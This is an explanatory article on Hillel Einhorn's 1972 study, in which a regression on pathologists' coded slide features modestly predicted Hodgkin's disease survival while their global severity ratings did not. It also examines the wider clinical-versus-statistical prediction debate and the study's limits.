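# Einhorn's pathologist study: when a statistical model of experts' own observations predicts better than the experts

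## Two ways of turning observations into a prediction

A doctor may want to predict how long a patient will live, a parole board whether a prisoner will reoffend, or an admissions committee which applicants will do well. Each has to combine facts and impressions about a person into one prediction. An experienced professional can do this in their head, or a clerk can do it on paper with a fixed rule, often just a sum. Psychologists call the question of which works better clinical versus statistical prediction, and researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s. One of the best-known results came in 1972 from the American psychologist Hillel Einhorn. He found that pathologists' overall ratings of the severity of Hodgkin's disease had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while a formula built on tissue features that the same pathologists had scored did predict survival.

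To understand that result, we have to separate two tasks that experts usually do together. Observing and coding means picking out the aspects of a case that matter and scoring each one, for example by counting a certain type of cell on a slide. Each aspect an expert scores this way is a named feature. Combining means turning all the observations into one verdict. When experts do this in their heads, the verdict is a global rating and the method is clinical combination, whether the experts are clinicians, loan officers or admissions tutors. Statistical combination joins the scores by a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it. Older texts call it "actuarial" or "mechanical", and writers on hiring often contrast "mechanical" with "holistic", as *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) does.

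### Eight trees

In an imaginary case, a tree inspector checks eight old street trees for three faults, scoring each fault 1 if it is pronounced and 0 if it is not. Years later, somebody looks up how long each tree stood before it came down.

| Tree | Decay in trunk | Dead wood in crown | Lean | Years it stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
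| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight-line relation. It is 0 when there is no such relation and 1 or −1 when the relation is perfect. Decay correlates −.78 with years standing, dead wood −.39 and lean −.20. The minus signs mean only that trees with these faults tended to fall sooner. The validity of a prediction or rating is its correlation with the outcome that later occurred. If the inspector had also given each tree a global rating for danger, that rating's validity would be calculated in the same way. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the outcome that the prediction accounts for, so decay alone accounts for about 61 per cent of the variation in how long these trees stood.

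A weighted sum multiplies each score by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. The plainest version gives every fault a weight of one and so just counts faults. That count correlates −.79 with years standing. Regression is a procedure for finding the weights that fit best. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes it as choosing weights so as to maximise the correlation between the weighted sum and the outcome. For the eight trees it yields:

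years = 17 − 8 × decay − 4 × dead wood − 2 × lean

Tree A, with no faults, gets a prediction of 17 years and stood for 18. Tree F, decayed and leaning, gets a prediction of 7 years and stood for 4. Across all eight trees, the predictions correlate .90 with the outcomes.

### Why the fit is too good

The .90 overstates how well these weights would predict for trees in another street. Regression chose the weights using the known outcomes, so they partly reflect accidents that won't recur there, perhaps a storm that hit tree G. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it gets worse as the number of cases shrinks towards the number of weights.

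In the extreme case, the inspector might have records for only four trees, A, B, C and E. Regression then gives years = 18 − 6 × decay − 6 × dead wood − 4 × lean, which reproduces all four outcomes exactly, a correlation of 1.00. An exact fit is almost guaranteed when there are four numbers to choose (the starting value and three weights) and only four outcomes to match. For the other four trees, D, F, G and H, the formula predicts 8, 8, 6 and 2 years, but they stood for 12, 4, 2 and 6. Every prediction is wrong by four years, and the correlation drops to .22.

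Cross-validation tests a formula on cases that were not used to fit it, and only the correlation on those new cases fairly measures how well the formula predicts. When no new cases are available, a correction can be used instead. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) gives the squared correlation that a regression should reach by chance as k/(n − 1), where k is the number of features and n the number of cases. With three features and eight trees, that is 3/7, or .43, even if none of the features is related to falling over. With four trees, it is 3/3, or 1. The usual correction subtracts the chance value from the squared correlation and divides the result by one minus the chance value, which lowers the eight-tree figure from .81 to about .66.

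Dawes's rule of thumb is that it takes 15 or 20 cases per feature before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do, so the inspector, with three features, would need 45 to 60 trees.

Even a sound formula loses some accuracy on new cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl described a study of casework in which skilled readers rated a number of factors from a client's initial interview, and a crude index of those ratings predicted the client's later "movement", or progress. According to the passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the index had a validity of .62 on the cases used to build it and .52 on 47 new ones. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. This small study found the same pattern that Einhorn's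 did some two decades later.

### Meehl's question

Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* turned a dispute about the nature of psychology, over whether statistics can be applied to an individual, into something researchers could test. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport's objection from 1942: even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because the causes lie in the pattern of that person's life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the medical form of this argument by saying that a doctor's preference for one treatment also rests on what happened to earlier patients, so if every patient is unique, the doctor has no more to go on than the statistician.

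Meehl took a position between the two, though nearer to Hill's, and asked a narrower question. Given a fixed body of data about a case and a short list of possible outcomes, which predicts more accurately, a rule based on past frequencies or a clinician's judgement? Meehl left open-ended questions, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance, to clinicians. The data have to be in a form that a rule can use, and putting them in that form may take a skilled observer. Accuracy is averaged over many cases. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice something odd about one patient that no table contains, and predict correctly because of it, but held that such successes must be counted together with the clinician's other predictions. Recht thinks this last condition nearly decides the answer in advance, because a rule designed to do well on average will be hard to beat on average.

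Meehl set two main conditions for a fair comparison. Both methods must work from exactly the same data, and the formula must be protected against overfitting.

The same-data condition is harder to meet because clinicians usually know more than the formula contains, having met the patient or read the whole file. Dawes and Meehl, with David Faust, point out that if the formula still predicts better when the expert has all of its data and more, the difference in information cannot explain the result. If the expert predicts better, the comparison cannot show whether the reason is the additional information or a better way of combining the data. They knew of no study in which the formula had more information than the expert.

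Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota compared the two methods in the usual way. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude-test score into an equation whose weights came from an earlier group of students. The counsellors had both numbers, several further tests, an eight-page form filled in by the student, and their own interview with the student. Their predictions of college grades had a validity of .35 for men and .69 for women, compared with .45 and .70 for the clerk's. Meehl reported no significant difference in 1954, but *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) treats the gap for men as significant. On either reading, the additional information did not make the counsellors' predictions measurably better than the clerk's.

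Researchers commonly begin by asking experts which features they look at, but the experts may not know. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) raises the possibility that clinicians have little insight into how they reach their decisions. If so, a formula built on the features clinicians name may use different information than they do.

Researchers can guard against overfitting by cross-validating, as in Sarbin's study, by using a sample so large that the weights are stable, or by not fitting weights at all. The sociologist Ernest Burgess used no fitted weights in his 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He simply counted how many of 21 factors were favorable or unfavorable to each man's success on parole. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. According to Grove and Meehl, they were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting success but much less accurate at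 predicting failure. The psychiatrists were also undecided about a sizeable fraction of the men, while the count covered everyone.

Some of the evidence in Meehl's book fell short of the book's own standard because the formulas' weights had been fitted to the same group they were predicting. Meehl acknowledged this but said it was partly offset by the many studies in which researchers had set the weights by judgement or another less than optimal method. With those reservations, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one of the 16 to 20 studies Meehl reviewed. Later counts of well over a hundred comparisons leaned the same way.

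### Where the data come from is a separate matter

In this literature, "statistical" describes only how someone combines the data, so a formula can be statistical even if its inputs are all human impressions rather than laboratory values or test scores.

Phyllis Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy came close to that. Raters scored its 30 items from the patient's social history and a psychiatric examination. A few items were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. None was a psychological test, and Wittman set the weights by judgement, drawing on earlier studies. Adding up these impressions by rule predicted outcomes far better than the psychiatric staff did by discussing patients at their diagnostic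 conference. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale had predicted the result correctly for 90 per cent and the staff for 52 per cent. Among the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent. The therapy staff also judged the outcomes, which Grove and Meehl suspect helped the psychiatrists' score, if anything.

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer made the separation explicit by classifying prediction studies according to both how the researchers collected the data and how they combined them.

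| | Combined by judgement | Combined by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Collected by judgement (interviews, impressions, ratings) | Pure clinical | Trait ratings |
| Collected mechanically (test scores, records) | Profile interpretation | Pure statistical |

Sawyer had further categories for studies that used both kinds of data. One of them, the mechanical composite, puts ratings and test scores into a single formula. Pederson (1974), in *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods*, compared it with the pure clinical, trait-ratings and pure statistical methods in judging one group of managers. An interviewer's verdict and a formula based on test scores are in opposite corners of the grid, so they differ in both how the data are collected and how they are combined. Comparing them therefore mixes up the value of interviews with the value of formulas. A comparison along the top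 row keeps the human observer and changes only how the observations are combined. Einhorn's study belongs in that row, with the pathologists' global ratings in the left-hand cell and the formula built on their scores in the right.

The line between collecting and combining observations is less clear than a grid suggests. Dawes and colleagues ask whether an overall "gestalt" impression should go into a formula as one more input, or whether forming it already combines observations. They leave the question open, since someone has had to perceive and code almost every input to a formula. If the tree inspector adds a score for "general vigour", it is a named feature on the form, but it is also an overall rating that the inspector makes in their head from leaf colour, bark, new growth and perhaps the decay already scored in the first column.

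## The pathologists and the Hodgkin's disease slides

Einhorn published his comparison of the pathologists' scores with their global ratings in 1972 as *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination*, in the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Performance*. Pathologists already had a practical reason to look for signs of severity in slides of diseased tissue, because some patients with Hodgkin's disease lived many times longer than others and doctors wanted to predict which ones would.

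### A disease with an unpredictable course

Hodgkin's disease, now usually called Hodgkin lymphoma, is a cancer that typically begins in the lymph nodes, the small glands that filter fluid from the tissues and house immune cells. In *Relationship of Histologic Finding to Clinical Stages in Hodgkin's Disease*, the pathologist Robert Lukes wrote that some patients had a feverish illness and died within a few months, while others lived 15 years or more with hardly any symptoms.

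The history of Hodgkin's disease is more mixed than Dawes and colleagues suggested in 1993, when they retold Einhorn's study and called the disease previously untreatable, and hence fatal. Doctors began treating swollen nodes with X-rays at the start of the 20th century. According to *The Role of Radiotherapy in Hodgkin's Lymphoma*, the nodes shrank dramatically, though the improvement was often partial or short-lived. Textbooks of the 1940s called the disease fatal, but in 1947 a senior doctor in Toronto told the radiotherapist Vera Peters that their own patients sometimes seemed to be cured, and asked her to review the records. *Vera Peters and the curability of Hodgkin disease* recounts that she spent two years doing so by hand. By 1965 Lukes and other pathologists had examined tissue from 155 patients with confirmed Hodgkin's disease who had survived for more than ten years.

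Drug combinations later improved the outlook much more. *How I Follow Hodgkin Lymphoma in First Complete (Metabolic) Remission?* reports that the first successful combination offered a cure to half of patients, and that five-year relative survival is now 88.9 per cent. The patients in Einhorn's study had all died by 1972, before such treatment was widespread.

Peters found that survival depended most on how far the disease had spread when treatment began. In her scheme, stage I was localised disease, stage III was generalised disease, and stage II was in between. Lukes applied the scheme to 377 US Army cases from 1942 to 1945, nearly all young men, with 15 to 18 years of follow-up. Median survival was 9.1 years in stage I, 3.2 years in stage II and 1.3 years in stage III. *Survival in Hodgkin's Disease* found the same order in another group of patients, but with shorter medians of 54, 36.5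 and 6 months.

### What a biopsy slide shows

To confirm the diagnosis, a surgeon removes a lymph node or part of one, a technician cuts it into thin slices and stains them, and a pathologist studies the slices under a microscope. A histological feature is anything the pathologist can see there about the tissue's make-up.

The diagnosis depends on finding Reed-Sternberg cells, which are unusually large and abnormal. In a companion talk, *Pathological Aspects of Hodgkin's*, Lukes named their two most reliable signs: a huge, smooth-edged nucleolus (the round body inside a cell's nucleus) and a nucleus that has divided several times while the cell around it has not. Recognising these cells takes training, because harmless cells reacting to a viral infection can also have large nucleoli.

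Reed-Sternberg cells may sit among lymphocytes (small white blood cells), histiocytes (larger, paler immune cells), other white cells, patches of dead tissue and varying amounts of fibrous connective tissue. Lukes coded these components as rough numbers by giving each one between one and ten pluses, with each plus standing for about a tenth of the tissue.

Pathologists disagreed for decades about whether such features helped to predict survival. An early study by Rosenthal linked plentiful lymphocytes to a slower disease. Jackson and Parker later divided cases into three types, paragranuloma, granuloma and sarcoma, with the mildest first. Nearly everyone fell into the middle type, including 91 per cent of the Army cases, so the classification did little to predict survival for most patients. Two other groups of researchers found no definite relation between the tissue and the course of the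 disease.

Lukes and his co-workers replaced the three types with six. The table lists each type's typical appearance and median survival in the Army cases.

| Tissue type | Typical appearance | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| Lymphocytic and/or histiocytic, nodular | Mostly lymphocytes, in vague clumps; typical Reed-Sternberg cells rare | 16 years |
| Lymphocytic and/or histiocytic, diffuse | Lymphocytes or histiocytes spread evenly; typical Reed-Sternberg cells rare | 9.5 years |
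| Nodular sclerosis | Orderly bands of collagen, a tough fibrous protein | 11 years in stage I; between 1.2 and 3.2 in stages II and III |
| Mixed | Many kinds of cell; some disorderly fibrous tissue; Reed-Sternberg cells often numerous | 4.8 years in stage I; between 1.2 and 3.2 in stages II and III |
| Diffuse fibrosis | Few lymphocytes; irregular fibrous tissue; numerous Reed-Sternberg cells | 0.4 years in stage III |
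| Reticular | Few lymphocytes; numerous Reed-Sternberg cells | 0.6 years in stage III; 5.7 in stage I, from a small number of cases |

Slides with many lymphocytes tended to have few Reed-Sternberg cells, and vice versa. Lukes explained this pattern as a contest between the disease and the patient's defences. He took the lymphocytes as a sign of how well the patient was resisting, and thought this resistance governed both how fast the disease progressed and how far it spread.

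Most of the features have an obvious direction under this explanation. More lymphocytes should mean longer survival, and more Reed-Sternberg cells should mean shorter survival. Fibrous tissue is harder to score because its arrangement matters as well as its amount. Even in advanced disease, patients whose nodes contained orderly collagen bands had a median survival of more than a year, compared with about five months for those with disorderly fibrosis in stage III. A pathologist who scored only the total amount of fibrous tissue would put these two groups together, and no formula could separate them using that score.

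Part of the difference between the tissue types comes from stage. In the Army cases, 78 per cent of the nodular lymphocytic type were in stage I, while 62 per cent of the diffuse fibrosis type were in stage III. *Hodgkins-Disease* (Colby, Hoppe and Warnke, 1982), a later study at Stanford, analysed tissue features and clinical facts in 659 patients. Many tissue features were related to how long patients lived without a relapse, but age, stage and treatment mattered more. In the combined analysis, the only tissue features still related to this outcome were the number of lymphocytes, the number of fibroblasts (the cells that make fibrous tissue) and the amount of sclerosis. A slide therefore contains some information about a patient's future, but a prediction from the slide alone is unlikely to be very accurate.

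### How Einhorn set up the comparison

Einhorn used biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. All of them had died, so each had a definite survival time. For a patient who was still alive, Einhorn would have known only a minimum survival time. Including only patients who had died also left out people who went on living for decades, which affects how far the results generalise.

Three pathologists took part, one of them an internationally recognised authority. They named nine histological features that they considered relevant to the severity of the disease, and scored every slide on each of the nine. They also gave each slide a global rating of how severe the disease looked. By Dawes's account, they gave this rating just after scoring the slide's features. They did not have to state how many months they expected the patient to live.

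Einhorn could then compare two ways of predicting a patient's survival from the same slide. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a later analysis pooling many studies of expert judgement, records that survival in months. Each global rating was already a single number, so Einhorn could correlate the ratings directly with survival. Useful ratings would have a clearly negative correlation with months survived.

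To combine the nine scores into one number, Einhorn used regression to fit formulas to the first 100 cases, then cross-validated them on the remaining 93.

That test was essential because the regression had so many features. By the chance formula given earlier, a regression with nine features and 100 cases should reach a squared correlation of 9/99, or about .09, by luck alone. That is a correlation of about .30, so a result of that size in the first 100 cases would have been no evidence of a real relationship.

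One hundred cases for nine features is also only about 11 per feature, fewer than Dawes's 15 or 20. If anything, the sample size put the formulas at a disadvantage.

### What the ratings and the scores predicted

The global ratings, including the authority's, did not predict survival. Dawes reports that their correlations with survival time were all virtually zero, and that some were in the wrong direction, meaning that patients whose disease had looked worse lived very slightly longer. Correlations this close to zero are best read as no relation.

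The formulas did predict survival, though not strongly. Dawes and colleagues describe the relation as "modest but significant". With 93 cases, a correlation needs to be only about .20 to pass the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which would account for 4 per cent of the variation in survival. A formula of that strength would be of little use to a doctor advising one patient. The result is interesting because it contrasts with the ratings, which came from the same people and the same slides.

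That contrast rules out several simple explanations. The slides can't have been uninformative, since the scores taken from them predicted survival. The pathologists also can't have been looking at the wrong things, or scoring them too erratically to be useful, because the formulas used only the nine scores they gave.

The pathologists also had more information than the formulas. They could see the whole slide, including details that none of the nine scores recorded, and could use those details in the global rating. Dawes and colleagues therefore class the study among those in which the formula predicted better than the expert despite using only part of the expert's information. The formulas did have one important advantage, because regression had set their weights using the known survival times of 100 patients.

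A made-up example shows how information can be present in the scores and missing from the rating. Two slides are scored from 0 to 5 for lymphocytes and for Reed-Sternberg cells. The first slide scores 4 on both, and the second scores 1 on both. A pathologist who thinks the two features equally important, one favourable and the other unfavourable, will see each slide as evenly balanced and rate the two cases equally severe. But if past patients' survival followed the rule

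months = 20 + 8 × lymphocytes − 2 × Reed-Sternberg cells

then the first patient can expect 44 months and the second 26. The pathologist has observed everything needed to tell these patients apart, and has chosen the right direction for both features. The difference disappears only when the two scores become one judgement.

### The expert as a measuring instrument

Einhorn's title proposes that the expert do the measuring and a formula do the combining. No ruler or chemical test could measure how disorderly the fibrous tissue on a slide was, but a pathologist could look at it and give it a score. The organisation that needs the prediction then treats the pathologist's scores as readings from a measuring instrument.

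The procedure can be used outside medicine. *Making decisions from an interview*, a study whose subtitle repeats Einhorn's title, applies it to impressions from a structured interview. A bank could do the same with a loan officer's impressions of businesses if it kept records of which ones later failed.

Experts still do much of the work under the proposal. They decide which features belong on the form, and they need enough skill to score them. For fibrous tissue, they have to notice that its arrangement matters and score the orderly and disorderly kinds separately. They give up the final verdict, which is usually the part of the job that carries the most authority.

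If experts are instruments, we can ask whether they give the same reading twice and agree with one another, as we would with thermometers. Einhorn took up questions of this sort in *Expert Judgment: Some Necessary Conditions and an Example*, published in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 1974. The example again used three medical pathologists. The paper's conditions follow the steps of a judgement, which are identifying the cues (psychologists' term for the pieces of evidence a judge uses), measuring them and combining them.

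Experts in the same field should first group the cues in similar ways. If one pathologist treats two appearances as signs of the same process and another treats them as unrelated, their scores will mean different things even under the same headings on the form.

The measurements should then be reliable, so that an expert who sees a slide again gives it much the same score. Reliability limits validity, because a score that varies at random cannot follow the outcome closely. In standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. For example, if a pathologist's lymphocyte scores on two viewings correlate .64, those scores can correlate at most .80 with survival, however important lymphocytes are.

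Einhorn also asked for convergent validity, meaning that different experts give similar scores to the same feature, and discriminant validity, meaning that an expert's scores for different features measure different things. A pathologist who decides at a glance that a slide looks bad, and then marks every feature accordingly, has recorded a single impression nine times. This is hard to check in Hodgkin's disease. Lukes found that lymphocytes and Reed-Sternberg cells vary inversely, so a strong negative correlation between the two scores might come from the tissue or from the pathologist's expectations. Comparing the scores of several pathologists helps to separate these possibilities. The measurements should also be largely free of bias, such as a tendency to score every slide too high.

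The last condition is that experts should weight and combine the cues in similar ways. If two recognised experts agree on every score but reach opposite verdicts, at least one of them must be combining the scores badly.

Einhorn claimed only that these conditions were necessary, not that they were sufficient. Experts who trained together may agree closely because they share the same mistake. Researchers can check the conditions without knowing any outcomes, which is useful in the many fields where outcomes take years to arrive or are never recorded. In the 1972 study, survival times were available, and they showed that the pathologists' severity ratings were unrelated to how long the patients lived. Measuring agreement could not have revealed this, because all three pathologists could have agreed on every slide and still given ratings unrelated to survival.

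### How Dawes made the study well known

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (December 1972), Dawes argued that human judges should play no part in predictions of this kind, except perhaps in choosing which variables to include. He first supported this with four examples other than Einhorn's study. Judges in these examples predicted psychiatric diagnoses, students' grades, faculty ratings of students, and the values that experimenters had assigned to drawings of ellipses.

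In the first three examples the information came as numbers, such as test scores and grade averages, and in the fourth it was the size, shape and greyness of a drawing. None required an expert to examine something complicated and put it into a form that a formula could use. The examples could show that people combine information badly, but not how well experts observe. Dawes pointed out that the studies left out anything that could not be assessed without the clinician there, such as how much the clinician liked or disliked a patient.

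By 1979, when *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* appeared in *American Psychologist*, Dawes was giving experts a larger role. He wrote in the article that they are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". He first cited research on chess, which had found that grandmasters consider no more moves than lesser experts do. Their advantage is that they see the board in a way that brings the right moves to their attention. Dawes then described Einhorn's pathologists as perhaps the best illustration of the difference between knowing what to look for and being able to put it all together.

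The pathologists suited this argument better than the chess players. A grandmaster sees the position and chooses the move, so a won game does not show how much each ability contributed. Einhorn had separate records of what the pathologists saw and what they concluded, so he could test each against the same outcome.

Dawes also explained how features must be coded for a weighted sum to work. Each feature should have what Dawes calls a conditionally monotone relation to the outcome, which means that a higher score always goes with a better outcome, or always with a worse one, whatever the other scores are. The lymphocyte score meets this condition if more lymphocytes go with longer survival both in patients with many Reed-Sternberg cells and in patients with few. The relation does not have to be a straight line, because a weighted sum will usually come close enough as long as the direction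 is constant. A score for total fibrous tissue could easily fail, since the same high score might mean orderly bands in one patient and disorderly fibrosis in another. On this view, much of what an expert contributes is defining features that a simple sum can use.

The passage that introduced many readers to the study is only a few sentences long. It gives no figure for how well the coded features predicted survival and omits the second group of patients on whom Einhorn tested the formulas, so a reader could easily conclude that the formula predicted survival well.

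Dawes and colleagues describe the study more carefully in their 1993 chapter. They include the nine features, the separate steps of developing and validating the formulas, and the word "modest". They also make the study part of a larger argument by listing ten areas of prediction in which statistical combination had done better than experts. They cite several studies for some areas, such as academic success and parole violation, but only Einhorn's for longevity.

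## What the pathologist study can and cannot support

Dawes cited Einhorn's pathologists as evidence that experts code information better than they combine it. The argument depends on two assumptions, that the formulas succeeded because the pathologists scored the slides well and that the pathologists' ratings failed because they combined the information badly. Either assumption could be wrong.

### Severity and survival

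Einhorn asked the pathologists how severe the disease looked, then compared their answers with the number of months each patient lived. A pathologist might reasonably call this comparison unfair, because "severe" could mean that the disease has destroyed most of the node's normal structure, that it is growing fast, or that it has reached a late stage. Which type of the disease counts as mildest can also depend on how doctors measure outcome. In Colby and colleagues' study of Stanford patients, those with nodular sclerosis had the best total survival, but those with the lymphocyte-rich type went longest without a relapse.

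This objection would explain a weak correlation better than it explains one near zero. The pathologists chose the nine features as signs of severity too, and the scores on those features did predict survival. They also did not need to estimate survival in months, because a correlation measures only whether higher ratings tend to go with shorter lives. If a severity rating is unrelated to how soon patients die of a fatal disease, it is hard to see how a doctor could use it.

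A study in which experts tried to predict the outcome itself would still be better. Dawes and colleagues describe one such study, by John Carroll and co-workers, of parole in Pennsylvania. Interviewers rated prisoners on their prognosis under supervision, their risk of future crime, their risk of dangerous crime and their potential for assault. Within a year about a quarter of the parolees had failed, for example by committing an offence, absconding or breaking the terms of their release. None of the ratings predicted any of these outcomes, and the largest correlation was .06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison-rule violations had a correlation of .22, although the interviewers had this information too.

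The parole interviewers' ratings had some predictive value. Among parolees who committed new crimes, the ratings of assaultive potential correlated .27 with how serious those crimes were, though a yes-or-no record of past heroin use correlated .45. The comparison is also flawed, because the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. The prisoners who most worried the interviewers therefore probably stayed in prison, where nobody could find out whether the worry was justified. The parole study shows that asking experts for the right prediction does not guarantee a good one, but it does not show what survival times Einhorn's pathologists would have predicted if asked.

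### The hundred survival times

Regression set the formulas' weights using the survival times of 100 patients. The pathologists got no such help during the study. They may therefore have predicted less well because they didn't know which features mattered most, rather than because they couldn't weigh nine features at once.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having the pathologists study the first 100 slides with the survival times attached, then predict survival for the other 93. If they still did worse than the formulas, a lack of feedback would no longer be a good explanation. Einhorn's design did not include this step, so the result is stronger evidence about what these experts did with the knowledge they had than about what people can learn to do.

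That knowledge came from years of practice, and one of the three was an international authority. But practice teaches people to predict only if they find out what happened. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check their prognoses against their clients' lives years later, and how many keep written records that would stop them from misremembering their predictions. A pathologist may get even less feedback, since other doctors treat the patient and the outcome may take a decade. Einhorn's comparison is therefore quite realistic for a hospital choosing between a pathologist's verdict and a formula built from its own records, because the formula can use the outcomes of old cases and a pathologist rarely can.

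To isolate the effect of how observations are combined, a psychologist needs a formula whose weights do not come from outcomes. Wittman's scale for patients receiving electroshock therapy came close, because Wittman set its weights by judgement, and it still did far better than the psychiatric staff. Fitted weights are therefore less likely to account for the whole advantage of formulas in general. They could still do so for Hodgkin's disease, where the right weights may have been much harder to guess.

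### The unscored parts of the slide

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl treated Einhorn's study as a fair comparison, and one of their conditions for fairness was that both methods use the same data. Four years later they wrote that the formulas had used only part of what the pathologists could see. The two descriptions are not quite consistent, because a slide contains much more information than the nine scores the formulas used.

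The later chapter sorts comparisons by how the expert's information overlaps with the formula's. The two sets of information can be identical, separate or partly overlapping, or one can contain the other, as in Einhorn's study.

This correction strengthens the case for the formulas, because having more information cannot explain why the pathologists predicted worse. Adding the unscored details to the formulas might have improved their predictions further, and with enough cases should not have made them much worse.

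The argument covers facts about the individual patient, but not the 100 survival times, which the regression used and the pathologists never saw. It also doesn't establish exactly where the pathologists went wrong. They may have given the nine features poor weights, or they may have weighted them sensibly and then let some striking but irrelevant detail on the slide change their judgment. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant data can distract clinicians.

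They recommend giving the experts and the formula the same data in comparisons of this kind, where possible. One way would be to hide the slides and ask the pathologists to rate each case from the nine scores alone. Another would be to have the pathologists score whatever else had influenced them and add those scores to the formula. They admit that the second is difficult when the basis of a judgement is unclear, citing the uncoded characteristics of Einhorn's biopsies as an example.

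### How strong is a modest result?

In an essay on clinical expertise, Luchins (2012) wrote that the pathologists' variables could "successfully predict survival time" when put into a regression. This wording omits the qualifier "modest," which gave the main statistical reason for caution.

In the first 100 cases, a formula using nine useless features would typically reach a correlation of about .30 by chance. Because chance results vary, a nine-feature formula would need a correlation of about .41 in those cases to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

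The evidence for the formulas therefore comes from the other 93 cases, where the threshold is only about .20. Those results still call for some caution because the study involved more than one formula. A useless formula has a one-in-20 chance of passing the test, so a reader who looked at three such formulas and reported only the best could have a nearly 15 per cent chance of reporting a lucky pass.

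Showing that the formula predicts survival better than the ratings requires testing whether their correlations with survival differ from each other, a step that short accounts of the study leave out. Showing only that the formula's correlation differs from zero, while the rating's does not, is weaker evidence. Suppose that a formula correlates .20 with survival in the 93 cases and a rating correlates zero. If the formula's predictions are unrelated to the ratings, the gap between the two correlations has to be about .29 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If they correlate .5 with each other, a gap of about .20 is enough. A formula whose correlation with survival is only just significant could therefore fail to be significantly better than the rating.

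The ratings' correlations are more precise because they cover all 193 patients, with a margin of error of about ±.14. Even so, a rating with a true validity of .10 could easily have shown a correlation of zero. It is therefore safer to conclude that the pathologists' ratings contained very little information about survival than that they contained none. The results were similar for all three pathologists.

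### Three judges and 193 deaths

Three experts is a small sample. Even if 63 per cent of all pathologists could give severity ratings that predicted survival, three chosen at random would include none of them about one time in 20. Einhorn's three were not chosen at random, and one was a leading authority, which should have improved the experts' chances. But the three named a single set of features and rated the same slides, so their failures aren't independent.

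Dawes and colleagues answer such objections by pointing to the other studies. Each study, taken alone, has an alternative explanation or two, but a critic who wants to reject the general pattern has to find a different explanation for parole, bankruptcy, psychiatric diagnosis and so on, usually without supporting data. This argument defends well the general claim that formulas combine data better than experts do. It gives weaker support to the more specific claim about coding, because many of those comparisons used test scores or records that no expert had to extract from anything as complicated as a biopsy.

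The choice of patients may matter more than the number of pathologists. Everyone in the sample had died. In the Army cases that Lukes studied, patients with the mildest tissue type had a median survival of 16 years, so a sample of the dead would probably have missed many of them. A pathologist might be good at telling such patients from those who would die within a few years, yet poor at ranking the latter by how long they would live. Einhorn's study would not have measured the ability to tell the two groups apart.

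Leaving out long survivors also narrows the range of survival times, which lowers correlations. If it halved the spread, a rating that correlated .40 with survival among all patients would still correlate about .21 among those who died, assuming a straight-line relation. The narrower range would have lowered the formulas' correlations too, yet they still predicted survival to some extent. The result applies most securely to ranking patients who will die of the disease, at a time when most treatment could only slow the disease.

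### What a slide cannot tell a doctor

The ratings and formulas left out the patient's age, the stage of the disease and the treatment, all of which mattered more than the tissue in the Stanford cases. Colby and colleagues found that the number of lymphocytes, one of the few tissue features that kept some value there, helped to predict relapse in the whole group but not among patients with nodular sclerosis, who made up 60 per cent of it. One weight for lymphocytes would therefore be too high for some patients and too low for others.

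Other researchers found more prognostic information in the tissue. Patchefsky, Brodovsky and colleagues, in *Hodgkin's disease. A clinical and pathologic study of 235 cases*, reported that tissue type and stage were both strongly related to survival. Nodular sclerosis was a good sign only in stages I and II, so its meaning depended on how far the disease had spread. *Infiltration of eosinophils in Hodgkin's disease involved lymph nodes predicts prognosis* (1993) examined a single feature, the number of eosinophils, a kind of white blood cell. Of 140 patients, 26 had more than 200 eosinophils in ten microscope fields, and heavy infiltration was the most important predictor of disease-free survival in the analysis. So the predictive value of a slide depends a good deal on which features researchers count, which patients they study and which outcome they choose.

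Leaving out age, stage and treatment affects what we can say the formulas detected. Lukes had found that some tissue types were much more common in advanced disease, so a low lymphocyte score may have predicted an early death partly because it indicated a late stage. A doctor who already knew the stage would then learn less from the formula than its correlation suggests. The omission does not obviously favour the formulas over the pathologists, whose ratings also came from the slides.

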